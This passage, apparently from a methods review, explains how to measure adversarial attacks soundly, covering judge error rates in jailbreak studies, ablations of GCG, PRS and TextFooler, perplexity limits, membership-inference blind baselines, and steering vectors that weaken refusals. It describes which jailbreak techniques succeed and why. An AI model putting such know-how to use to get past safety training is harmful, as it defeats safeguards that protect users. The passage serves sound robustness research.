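Most studies have no answer key, so they need to know how often their judge is wrong. Let α be the true success rate, with one response per goal. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Real successes make up α of the responses and contribute TPR·α to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR·(1 − α). Adding the two gives:

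expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In their example, the true success rate is 50% on both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The following error rates produce that result:

| Out of 100 responses | Model A | Model B |
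|---|---|---|
| TPR / FPR | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.76 / 0.16 |
| Real successes accepted | 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Failures accepted | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Measured successes | 60 | 46 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge accepts too many failures from Model A and misses too many successes from Model B. A researcher who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate would have no warning of this. With both error rates for each model, the researcher could rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

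α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both models. The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because small errors in estimating them then cause large errors in the result.

By the same arithmetic, a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose the first attack truly succeeds on 40% of goals and the second on 30%. If the judge counts 80% of real successes and 10% of failures as successes for the first attack, and 90% and 40% for the second, the measured success rates are 38% and 55%.

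Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges' error rates vary between target models. In one study, two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may also cause more false positives than other attacks if they lead the target to produce irrelevant text that looks like an answer.

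For the translation attack, the formula gives keyword matching a false positive rate of 96%, if the usefulness judge was right about all 150 cases and keyword matching accepted all four real successes. Under those assumptions, keyword matching also accepted 140 of the 146 failures. Nguyen and colleagues chose among four responses to each request, so this rate applies to the whole procedure. The rate for a single response could be lower, because each additional response is another chance for a false positive.

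### Comparing judges with people

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Five people rated each response, and the median rating served as the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and the StrongREJECT judge by 0.01. Souly and colleagues also ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by human ratings and by each judge's scores. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for the StrongREJECT judge and −0.39 for keyword matching, so keyword matching tended to rank attacks higher when people ranked them lower.

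In September 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compared six widely used judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. One set has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. The other has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini and no refusals, and people labelled 73 of these responses as successes. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and the study used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from their instructions and procedures.

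JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, did best on both sets. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the larger set and 95.2% on the smaller, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was among the weakest.

On the smaller set, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but a judge that rejected every response would have been 78% accurate, because most of the responses were failures. Only 64.7% of the responses the JailbreakBench judge accepted were real successes. The published figures imply that it accepted about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so it measured a success rate of about 26%, when the true rate was 22%. A judge can therefore get the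 overall rate nearly right while misjudging many individual responses, and the errors might not cancel out with another attack or model.

These results do not settle which judge to use on translated requests. Both sets are entirely in English, and neither includes a translation attack. JADES and the larger set have the same developers, so they may share assumptions about what counts as success, although JADES also led on the other set. Running the judges on the same language model made the comparison fairer, but their accuracy may be different on the models their developers chose.

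### Test questions that measure something else

Even a perfect judge gives a misleading success rate if the requests are unsuitable. Many of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined were harmless, and in some categories, such as adult content, the success rate without any attack reached 80% to 94%. The jailbreak comparison that used these requests reported success rates above 80% on political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this does not show the models broke the policy, because most of the political requests did not clearly ask for anything it forbids.

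Souly and colleagues found other kinds of faulty question in popular test sets. One request asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. Another asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model should not have. An unanswerable question lowers the success rate under a strict judge, but may raise it under a lenient one if the model makes something up. Repeated questions also make a set look more varied than it is. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Nguyen and colleagues used a selection of 50 meant to remove near-duplicates, but it still has three such requests.

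For their benchmark, Souly and colleagues kept only 25 of the AdvBench requests and 12 of the 100 requests that Huang and colleagues used for generation exploitation. They removed any request that at least one of nine well-known models answered without an attack, then rejected vague or unanswerable ones by hand. A person with internet access should be able to write a good answer to each remaining question within an hour, so labellers have something to check against. But because the filter selects for refusal, a low rate of answers to the final 313 questions without an attack is weak evidence of how often those nine models refuse harmful requests in general.

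### Validating a judge for each attack and target

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each attack and each target model. For translated requests, people would need to label responses in every language tested, including responses that are willing but empty and responses that translate the request back into English. As with repeated requests, the validation must also cover any step that picks the best of several responses. Nguyen and colleagues advise labelling a representative sample as well as the cases on which judges disagree, since judges can make the same mistake.

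Estimating a judge's false positive and true positive rates requires enough examples of both failed and successful attacks. If people identify 50 failed responses from one attack on one model, and the judge correctly rejects all of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). Estimating the true positive rate requires real successes, and a weak attack may produce hardly any. Few of Souly and colleagues' attacks worked on the first three models they tried, so they added responses from Dolphin, which gave them a positive control for the judge. Such responses show whether a judge can recognise a harmful answer, though its error rate may differ on answers from the model under attack.

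Nguyen and colleagues used eight attacks and three models. Fifty failed responses for each combination would come to 1,200 responses. Souly and colleagues obtained human ratings for 1,361 responses on a budget of $2,500.

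## Which part of an attack does the work

Most attacks have several parts, such as a template, a search for extra wording and a rule about which inputs are allowed. Even when the successes have been confirmed, the overall success rate does not show which part produced them. Researchers can find out through ablation, which means removing one part at a time or holding it constant.

The clearest examples come from older attacks on programs that classify text. A classifier might label a film review as positive or negative. The attacker replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes, and the attack is meant to count as a success only if the review still means the same thing. If a review has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with ten replacements each, that is about 7 × 10^20, far too many to test, so the attack needs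 a search method. It also needs limits on which edits are close enough to the original.

### Better searches or looser limits

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising versions of a text. A year later, another team reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, which ranks words by importance and replaces them one at a time. But TextFooler also accepted looser synonyms, requiring a similarity score of 0.5 between the old word and the new one, while the genetic attack required 0.75. The higher success rate could have come from the search method, the looser similarity requirement or both.

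Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that papers proposing a new search method often changed the allowed edits as well. They ran several search methods under three fixed sets of allowed edits, each with its own source of replacement words. These were the success rates on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with BERT, a widely used language model, as the classifier:

| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
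|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Most important words first | 33.2% | 92.3% | 55.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 89.3% | 62.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 74.9% |

Changing the allowed edits while keeping the same search moved the rate by 42 to 59 points, compared with at most 17 to 24 points for changing the search while keeping the same edits. A paper that changed both could therefore report a large improvement even if its search was worse than the old one. Particle swarm, the best search, averaged 20,279 queries to the classifier per success with word vectors, compared with 187 for replacing the most important words first.

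### How far success fell under stricter limits

A fixed set of limits makes the comparison fair, but the limits may still be too loose. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the threshold at 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

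In one supposed success, TextFooler replaced a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also judge the new text negative, so it is hard to call this a mistake by the classifier.

People in the 2018 paper's study found its altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues think asking about similarity is part of the problem, because two sentences that differ by one word can look alike and mean different things. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, also found that many attacks produced unnatural language and did not preserve the correct label.

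Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened the limits on how it could change the text. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between whole sentences, using human ratings to help choose these thresholds, and added a grammar checker.

| Reviews | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
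| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two more test sets, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The Yelp edits still fell slightly short of the threshold of 4, so even 5.3% may be too high.

Most of the original successes depended on edits that the stricter rules exclude. The share of texts with a weakness may still be higher than 5% to 15%, because the similarity scores measure meaning imperfectly and strict thresholds probably block some edits that people would accept.

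To compare the two searches fairly, Morris and colleagues ran each of them under both sets of limits, on 1,000 examples from the Movie Review set:

| Search | TextFooler's original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 12.0% |

This two-by-two design reverses the impression left by the original comparison. The genetic algorithm did better under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser limits. Changing the search made a difference of 1.4 to 3.9 points, while changing the limits made a difference of more than 80. The 1.4-point lead is 14 texts in 1,000 and could easily be due to chance. The genetic algorithm also needed more than 40 times as many queries, so it is the more successful search only for an attacker who can make that many.

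### Parts that depend on each other

In that experiment, each search gained about the same from looser limits. Ablation is harder to interpret when the effect of one part depends on another. In the following invented results, a jailbreak has two parts, a template and a search for extra wording:

| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 10% |
| Template only | 12% | 58% |
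| Search only | 11% | 57% |
| Template and search | 60% | 60% |

In Case 1, the template and the search work only together. Removing the template from the full attack lowers success by 49 points, and removing the search lowers it by 48. A researcher who tried only one of these removals would credit that part with nearly all of the attack's success. The two losses add up to 97 points, although the full attack gains only 50 over the plain request. A researcher who instead added each part on its own to the plain request would find gains of one or two points and might discard both.

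Case 2 is misleading in the opposite way. Removing either part reduces the gain by no more than three points, so neither seems to matter, but either part alone produces nearly all of the gain.

The four rates together reveal the dependence. The usual measure, called the interaction, is:

both parts − template only − search only + neither part

The interaction between the two parts is the gain from using both minus the sum of the gains from using each alone. It would be zero if the gains simply added up. It is 60 − 12 − 11 + 10 = 47 points in Case 1 and −45 points in Case 2. For the two searches that Morris and colleagues tested, it is 2.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 examples.

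Yoo and colleagues' experiments show a clearer interaction between the order in which an attack replaces words and the source of the replacements. An attack has to replace words in some order, so the team used a random order for comparison. Choosing the most important words first gained 20 points over random order with HowNet's replacements, but only about three points with word vectors and one with WordNet. If the team had tested only WordNet, the ordering step would have looked almost useless.

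Something like Case 2 may explain an odd result in Morris and colleagues' ablation, in which they removed the three stricter limits one at a time. Without the word-similarity limit, attack success rose by 42 to 73 points, depending on the test set. It rose by 18 to 31 points without the sentence-similarity limit, and by less than two without the grammar checker. The last increase is surprisingly small because between 20% and 61% of TextFooler's altered texts contained grammatical errors before the team added the new limits. A checker added to TextFooler on its own would have rejected those texts, although the search might have found replacements. The strict similarity limits probably leave few ungrammatical edits for the checker to catch. Testing the checker without them would show how much it reduces attack success on its own.

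The number of conditions needed to test every combination doubles with each added part, so two parts need four conditions and five parts need 32. An estimate of an interaction also combines the sampling errors of four rates, so it requires more test cases than an estimate of a simple difference. A researcher who cannot test every combination can at least test each part by adding it to the plain request and by removing it from the full attack. A large difference between the two measured effects is a sign that the parts interact.

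### Jailbreaks under one fluency limit

Jailbreaks raise the same problem because some use readable prompts, while others use apparent nonsense that a simple filter could block. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attacks on 300 harmful requests under the same limits on fluency and computation.

They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher for more surprising text. From a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary prose and computer code, they counted how often each token follows another. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is:

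(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

Each P is the estimated probability that the second token of a pair follows the first. If all seven probabilities were one in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary stretches of text pass. They used a simple count rather than a language model's estimate so that the limit would be the same for every target model.

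Three of the attacks were designed to produce fairly natural text: PAIR, AutoDAN, which evolves a population of prompts, and BEAST, which extends the request with likely next tokens. The other two were GCG and PRS, which combines a ready-made template with a random search for extra text. The results on Vicuna-13B, a model with weak safeguards, show why the limit has to apply while the attack is running:

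| Attack | No fluency limit | Limit applied afterwards | Attack adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GCG | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 67% | 42% | 55% |
| BEAST | 32% | 26% | 32% |
| PAIR | 19% | 18% | 17% |

When the team discarded the finished prompts that broke the limit, the success rates of the two leading attacks, GCG and PRS, fell to zero and AutoDAN came first. But nothing in the GCG and PRS searches had penalized rare combinations of tokens. Once the team restricted each search to text within the limit, the original order returned. Discarding prompts afterwards shows only whether an attack happens to meet the limit, so it can underestimate how well the attack could do if its search took the limit into account.

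On Llama 2 7B, a more resistant model, the limit had a larger lasting effect. Even after adaptation, the success rate of PRS fell from 63% to 37% and that of GCG from 36% to 24%, while the other three attacks never exceeded 5%. But on Llama 3 8B, adapting PRS raised its rate from 49% to 56%. Boreiko and colleagues speculate that safety training had taught this model to treat rare tokens as a sign of an attack, so more ordinary text worked better.

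A later version of the paper used a stronger configuration of PRS. Without the fluency limit, its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 97%, compared with 16% in the first version. Discarding prompts that broke the limit reduced the average rate across ten models from 89% to zero for PRS and from 28% to about 1% for GCG, while the other attacks lost only a few points. After the attacks were adapted to the limit, their original order returned, as it had in the first version, although some of the individual rates had changed.

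The results also depend on how strict the limit is. Many adapted prompts would still look strange to a human reader, because the limit is designed to let almost all ordinary text through. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the team tightened the limit so that 99% of ordinary text passed, and PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. A provider would have to decide whether that protection was worth blocking legitimate users more often.

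The limit on computation is less informative. In the first version, it was 10^19 arithmetic operations, including those of any auxiliary models. Each attack kept its own stopping rule, and many stopped well before the limit, so the attacks did not use equal amounts of computation. The count also excludes the work that went into ready-made templates, and this omission favours PRS and AutoDAN.

### Taking the model out of a membership test

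Sometimes the most useful part to remove is the target model. This has been important in research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to check whether the training data included copyrighted books or questions from a test. A typical attack relies on the model assigning higher probability to its training texts than to new ones.

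To test such an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Ideally, they would split one collection at random and train the model on only one part. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so many researchers have had to assemble the two groups afterwards.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested whether the texts labelled as training data in eight published datasets differed from those labelled as unseen in ways unrelated to the model. Their "blind" attacks use only the texts, without querying a model. If the two groups were properly matched, these attacks could do no better than guessing.

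In the WikiMIA dataset, members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later. The best published attack identified 43.2% of members while mislabeling 5% of non-members as members. Das and colleagues first wrote a rule that guesses "member" if the latest date in the text is before 2023. It identified 52.3% of members at the same error rate. They then trained a simple classifier on the words in 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%, where it identified 94.7% of members.

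With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the results would look like this:

| Method | Uses the model? | Members found | Non-members wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 50 | 50 |
| Best published attack | Yes | 432 | 50 |
| Dates only | No | 523 | 50 |
| Word classifier | No | 947 | 50 |

The word classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of both groups. The date rule needed no such training and still beat the published attack. Neither result rules out that the attack used information from the model to detect some training texts. But its score of 43.2% is no evidence that it did, because a method without access to the model can score higher.

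Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight datasets, although on some the margin was tiny. Several of these datasets had been designed to avoid the problem. One compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the vocabulary changed even in a month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a conference with a deadline that month. Another dataset used books from Project Gutenberg, all originally published between 1850 and 1910. The two groups of books were collected at different times, and in between the website had changed the format of its prefaces, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". Using such details, a blind attack found 55.1% of members with 1% false positives, compared with 18.8% for the best published attack. Using only the text of the books, it still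 found 16.6%.

Das and colleagues recommend using models whose training and test data were split at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with an official test set. If a developer filtered the training texts, the researcher should apply the same filter to the non-members.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. In most settings, the attacks barely beat random guessing. The team also built datasets in which the non-members were newer than the members, and according to Das and colleagues, the attacks improved as the time gap grew. This is good evidence that differences in date had inflated earlier results.

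The attacks may have performed near chance because membership leaves almost no trace in a large model that sees each text only a few times, as Duan and colleagues suggested, or because the attacks were too weak to find the trace. In a stronger kind of attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and uses them to work out how the target should respond in each case. This takes so much computation that earlier researchers had mostly avoided it for language models.

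Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied a stronger membership inference attack to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. It could beat guessing, so earlier attacks had detected almost no leakage partly because they were weak. But in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The stronger attack therefore detected a limited amount of leakage, at least for models of this size.

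A weak signal can still be useful if an investigator has many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined evidence from individual paragraphs to judge whether whole documents or collections were in the training data. They argue that existing attacks work on language models only when they can pool several documents. If members scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average, an attack comparing one text from each group would rank the pair correctly about 53% of the time. Averaging 400 independent texts from each group would raise this to about 92%. Averaging would also magnify a small difference in date or style between the groups, so the blind baseline needs to use the same number of texts.

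### Random changes that are not harmless

A blind baseline works because removing the model leaves nothing that could reveal what was in its training data. In other experiments, a control that has no effect of its own is harder to find. Steering, for example, changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). If a vector intended to make the model more cheerful or concise also makes it answer harmful requests, the cause may be that particular vector, or it may be that any disturbance of that size weakens refusals.

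The natural control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random changes to the activations also increased compliance with harmful requests. Assuming a rate of zero for the control would therefore overstate the chosen vector's effect. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests without steering, 15% with random vectors and 20% with the chosen vector. Steering with the chosen vector has raised the rate by 18 percentage points, but only five of them can be attributed to the choice of vector.

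Adding a large random vector to a model's activations can disrupt the model in general ways, even if refusal depends on a single direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along that direction, but adding it may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. Many models also rescale their activations before the next step, so a large addition in any direction leaves a smaller share for everything else, including the information that a request is harmful. Experiments are needed to determine which of these possible mechanisms matters in a given model.

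The direction of a steering vector can also matter. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models and found that steering did more damage when the vector overlapped with the direction associated with refusal. On one Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time without steering and 42% with a vector meant to increase "self-awareness". With simple jailbreaks added to the steering, the rate was 80%. A reader would also need the rate for the jailbreaks alone, the fourth cell of a two-by-two design, to tell whether steering and the jailbreaks reinforced each other.

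The study also removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, and the success rate fell. This supports the explanation, but the removal also shortens the vector, which could lower the success rate too. If a vector of length 10 loses a part of length 6, the remainder has length 8, so a suitable control would be the original vector scaled down to 8. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) provides some evidence against the simpler explanation that the shorter vector just steered the model less. Removing a single direction restored much of the models' safety while largely preserving the intended effect of steering, which a weaker vector would probably have reduced as well.

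These results are compatible with the effect of random vectors. Some vectors may interfere directly with refusal, while large random ones disrupt the model more broadly. To separate these effects, a researcher should add random vectors at the same layer and text positions as the chosen vector. The researcher should test many random vectors and report the spread, because any single one may be unusually harmful or harmless. Choosing the most harmful one for each request would turn the control into a best-of-K attack.

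A control vector of the same length as the steering vector may still disrupt the model by a different amount, so it helps to measure how well the steered model answers ordinary questions. Random text used as a control for GCG also needs caution, because Hughes and colleagues found that random changes to a request can themselves work as an attack.

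## Testing an attack on problems with known solutions

A failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack can find weaknesses when they exist. One positive control is to run the attack on problems known to have solutions.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this control in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* to test two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which search for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. They ran the attacks on three open models. GPT-2 is an older model that was not trained as a chatbot. LLaMA could chat but had no explicit safety training. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA that its developers had trained further to avoid toxic and otherwise harmful output.

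For each test, the team took a harmless conversation and chose a toxic target of one to three tokens. The attack could add up to 30 tokens to the user's side of the conversation, before or after the question. It succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the model's response.

| Target model | Safety training | ARCA, text before question | ARCA, text after question | GBDA, text before question | GBDA, text after question |
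|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The bottom row alone does not show that safety training made Vicuna robust. When the attacker's text came before the question, LLaMA resisted about as well without such training, so the training does not explain why the attacks failed there. When the text came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time against LLaMA and 8% against Vicuna, so Vicuna's extra training probably did help against ARCA there.

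GPT-2 serves as an ordinary positive control. ARCA's success rates of 67% and 84% on it show that the code worked and that the measurement could detect a success, but not that ARCA could find a solution on a model where solutions are rarer.

The judge probably did not cause the low success rates. Carlini and colleagues read a sample of the responses and found fewer than ten doubtful cases, such as one in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking. Counting such responses as successes raises an attack's measured rate.

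### Solving the problems by brute force first

In a talk about *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini said that an attack could have failed either because it was bad or because the alignment worked. To tell these apart, the team wrote a new set of problems and solved them by brute force before testing the attacks on them. They used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation.

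The team began with many short passages from Wikipedia. They placed every possible token sequence of a certain length before each passage, or a million random sequences if there were too many to try, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. For some passages, the output hardly ever changes. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", whatever the earlier text. But if the earlier text opens a bracket just before the name, GPT-2 will probably close the bracket instead. The team kept passages like this and chose the rarest output of each as the target, which appeared for about one sequence in a million.

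Each attack then received the passage, the target and the same number of tokens to fill. It did not have to find the sequence that brute force had found, because any sequence that produced the target would count. The targets were not toxic, but this did not matter for a test of the search. There were eight sets of problems, which gave the attacker 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens and varied the length of the target. These were the average pass rates, including those for attacks that received extra tokens:

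| Tokens the attack could fill | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force solves every test problem by construction. ARCA failed to solve nearly 90% of them, and more than two-thirds even when it had ten times as many tokens.

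The solutions were rare but not unique. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences. If one in a million works, a two-token problem has about 2,500 solutions. At that rate, about 118,000 random guesses per problem would solve 11% of the problems. A random search with as many guesses as ARCA made would help show how much of ARCA's 11.1% success rate came from its method.

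Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on aligned models, which are harder to attack. This is plausible, but the 11.1% is not an estimate of ARCA's strength against Vicuna. ARCA had reached 67% and 84% on GPT-2 with toxic targets, so the problems with known solutions may have been harder. The attacker also had fewer tokens in these problems, except in the conditions that added extra ones. The result shows that ARCA can miss solutions that exist. The team concluded that the robustness of aligned text models remained an open question.

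ARCA and GBDA mostly worked on the tasks they were designed for, where the attacker's text could come immediately before the output, and "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" does not treat them as faulty. In a chat, the software inserts a marker that opens the model's turn, and the attacker cannot change it. The paper conjectures that a better text attack would succeed on aligned models, partly because its attacks through images worked every time.

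### A stronger attack on Vicuna

GCG confirmed the conjecture in July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it and compared it with three older attacks, including GBDA. In one test, the attack had to make the model produce an exact harmful string. In the other, it had to make the model attempt a harmful request. Every attack could choose 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. These were the success rates on Vicuna-7B, with 100 strings and 100 requests:

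| Attack | Exact harmful string | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% |

GCG's 88% score on matching strings is more convincing than its result on harmful requests, because a computer can check for an exact match without anyone having to judge what counts as harmful or useful. For the requests, Zou and colleagues used a looser criterion, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

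GBDA failed in both studies. If Zou and colleagues had used only GBDA, Vicuna would have looked robust again, and that conclusion would have been wrong. GBDA's 4% is also a rough negative control for GCG. Both attacks added the same number of tokens to the same requests, so adding text alone did not make Vicuna comply.

The comparison with the earlier study is inexact. Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA, and they placed the added text after the request or used it as the whole message, so their results do not cover the position in which LLaMA had resisted as well as Vicuna. The versions of Vicuna may also differ, because the earlier paper's appendix links to a variant called StableVicuna. The teams were not independent either, since Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers. Even with these caveats, GBDA's failure did not show that Vicuna was robust.

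GCG was less successful on Llama 2 7B Chat, at 57% for exact strings and 56% for individual requests. The failures could be due to Llama 2's safety training or to the limits of GCG, and the success rate isn't enough to tell which.

### Rebuilding a classifier so that a solution must exist

Carlini and colleagues took the general idea from Zimmermann and colleagues, who had used planted weaknesses to check published evaluations of image classifiers. A typical classifier converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer converts the features into a label. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced only the last layer, so the rebuilt classifier keeps most of what makes the original hard to attack.

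For each test image, the researchers usually made 999 altered copies within the size limit on the attack's changes, and one copy exactly at the limit. They then trained a new last layer to give the copy at the limit one label and the original image and the other 999 copies another. If the new layer classified them all correctly, the copy at the limit was a guaranteed solution, because the attacker was allowed to make that change and it altered the label. If the layer made any mistake, they skipped the image.

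Next, they attacked the rebuilt classifier using the method from the defence's original evaluation. They repeated the procedure for 512 images, and the attack passed if it found a solution at least 95% of the time.

Passing the test means little if solutions are easy to find by chance. To measure this, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a random attack, which tried 400 random changes within the same limit. A real attack should do much better than the random one. If the test is too hard, an attack that would break the original defence may still fail it. The researchers advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes, then checking that the random attack still does much worse.

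They used three attacks of different strengths on one defence to show how the test's difficulty affects its results. The strongest attack had reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0.71%, while the others had left it at about 8% and 32%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer of the planted solutions, but the strongest still found them all.

Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images. A successful attack has to change the label using an image that the detector accepts, so the planted image must also be one it accepts. But the detector may reject very few images in the rebuilt problem, and then an attack that ignores it could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the detector rejects the planted image and the attack has to find a rejected image. An attack has to pass both tests, which is unlikely unless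 it takes the detector into account.

Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences whose evaluations failed the test. The other two show that the test can reveal a flawed evaluation before anyone knows that the defence is weak.

The first was a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack found a planted solution for only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues discovered a coding error that let some of the classifier's internal statistics change during the attack. They corrected the error and increased the number of search steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted solution for 100% of images, and the defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

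The second defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector that the original attack had ignored. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together. It scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

A disadvantage of replacing the last layer is that it slightly changes the model being attacked. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and searched by brute force for weaknesses it already had. Carlini and colleagues later adapted this method to text. Even a small colour image can consist of 3,072 numbers, far too many to search completely, so the researchers allowed the image to change in only one to six directions at a time and searched a grid of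 points within those limits. They applied the same limits to PGD, a standard attack that follows the slope of the model's error.

An image counted as vulnerable if any of the searches found a weakness in it. On an undefended classifier, PGD with ten random starting points found a weakness in every vulnerable image. On a classifier with a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, PGD found weaknesses in 63% of the vulnerable images with one start, 86% with ten and 91% with 20. Random sampling found weaknesses in 88%, and the grid search in 95%.

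Lucas and colleagues conclude that the defence makes weaknesses harder for PGD to find, but not rarer. The results clearly show that they are harder to find. The evidence that they are not rarer is weaker, because each percentage is a share of the vulnerable images for that classifier and does not show how many images were vulnerable. The undefended classifier is essential to the argument because, without it, PGD's misses might have been a general limitation of PGD rather than an effect of the defence.

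### The weight of a failed attack

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a failed attack should change someone's mind. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any allowed input can make a model produce a particular harmful output. Let p be the probability, before the test, that no such input exists. The attack's power, w, is the probability that it finds a working input if there is one. If the attack fails, and the judge makes no mistakes, the probability that no working input exists becomes:

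p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − w))

Suppose a model can be made to produce 100 of 200 harmful outputs. An attack with 11% power will fail on the 100 impossible outputs and on about 89 of the others, so about 53% of its failures reflect real robustness. An attack with 95% power will fail on the 100 impossible outputs and about five others, so about 95% of its failures reflect real robustness.

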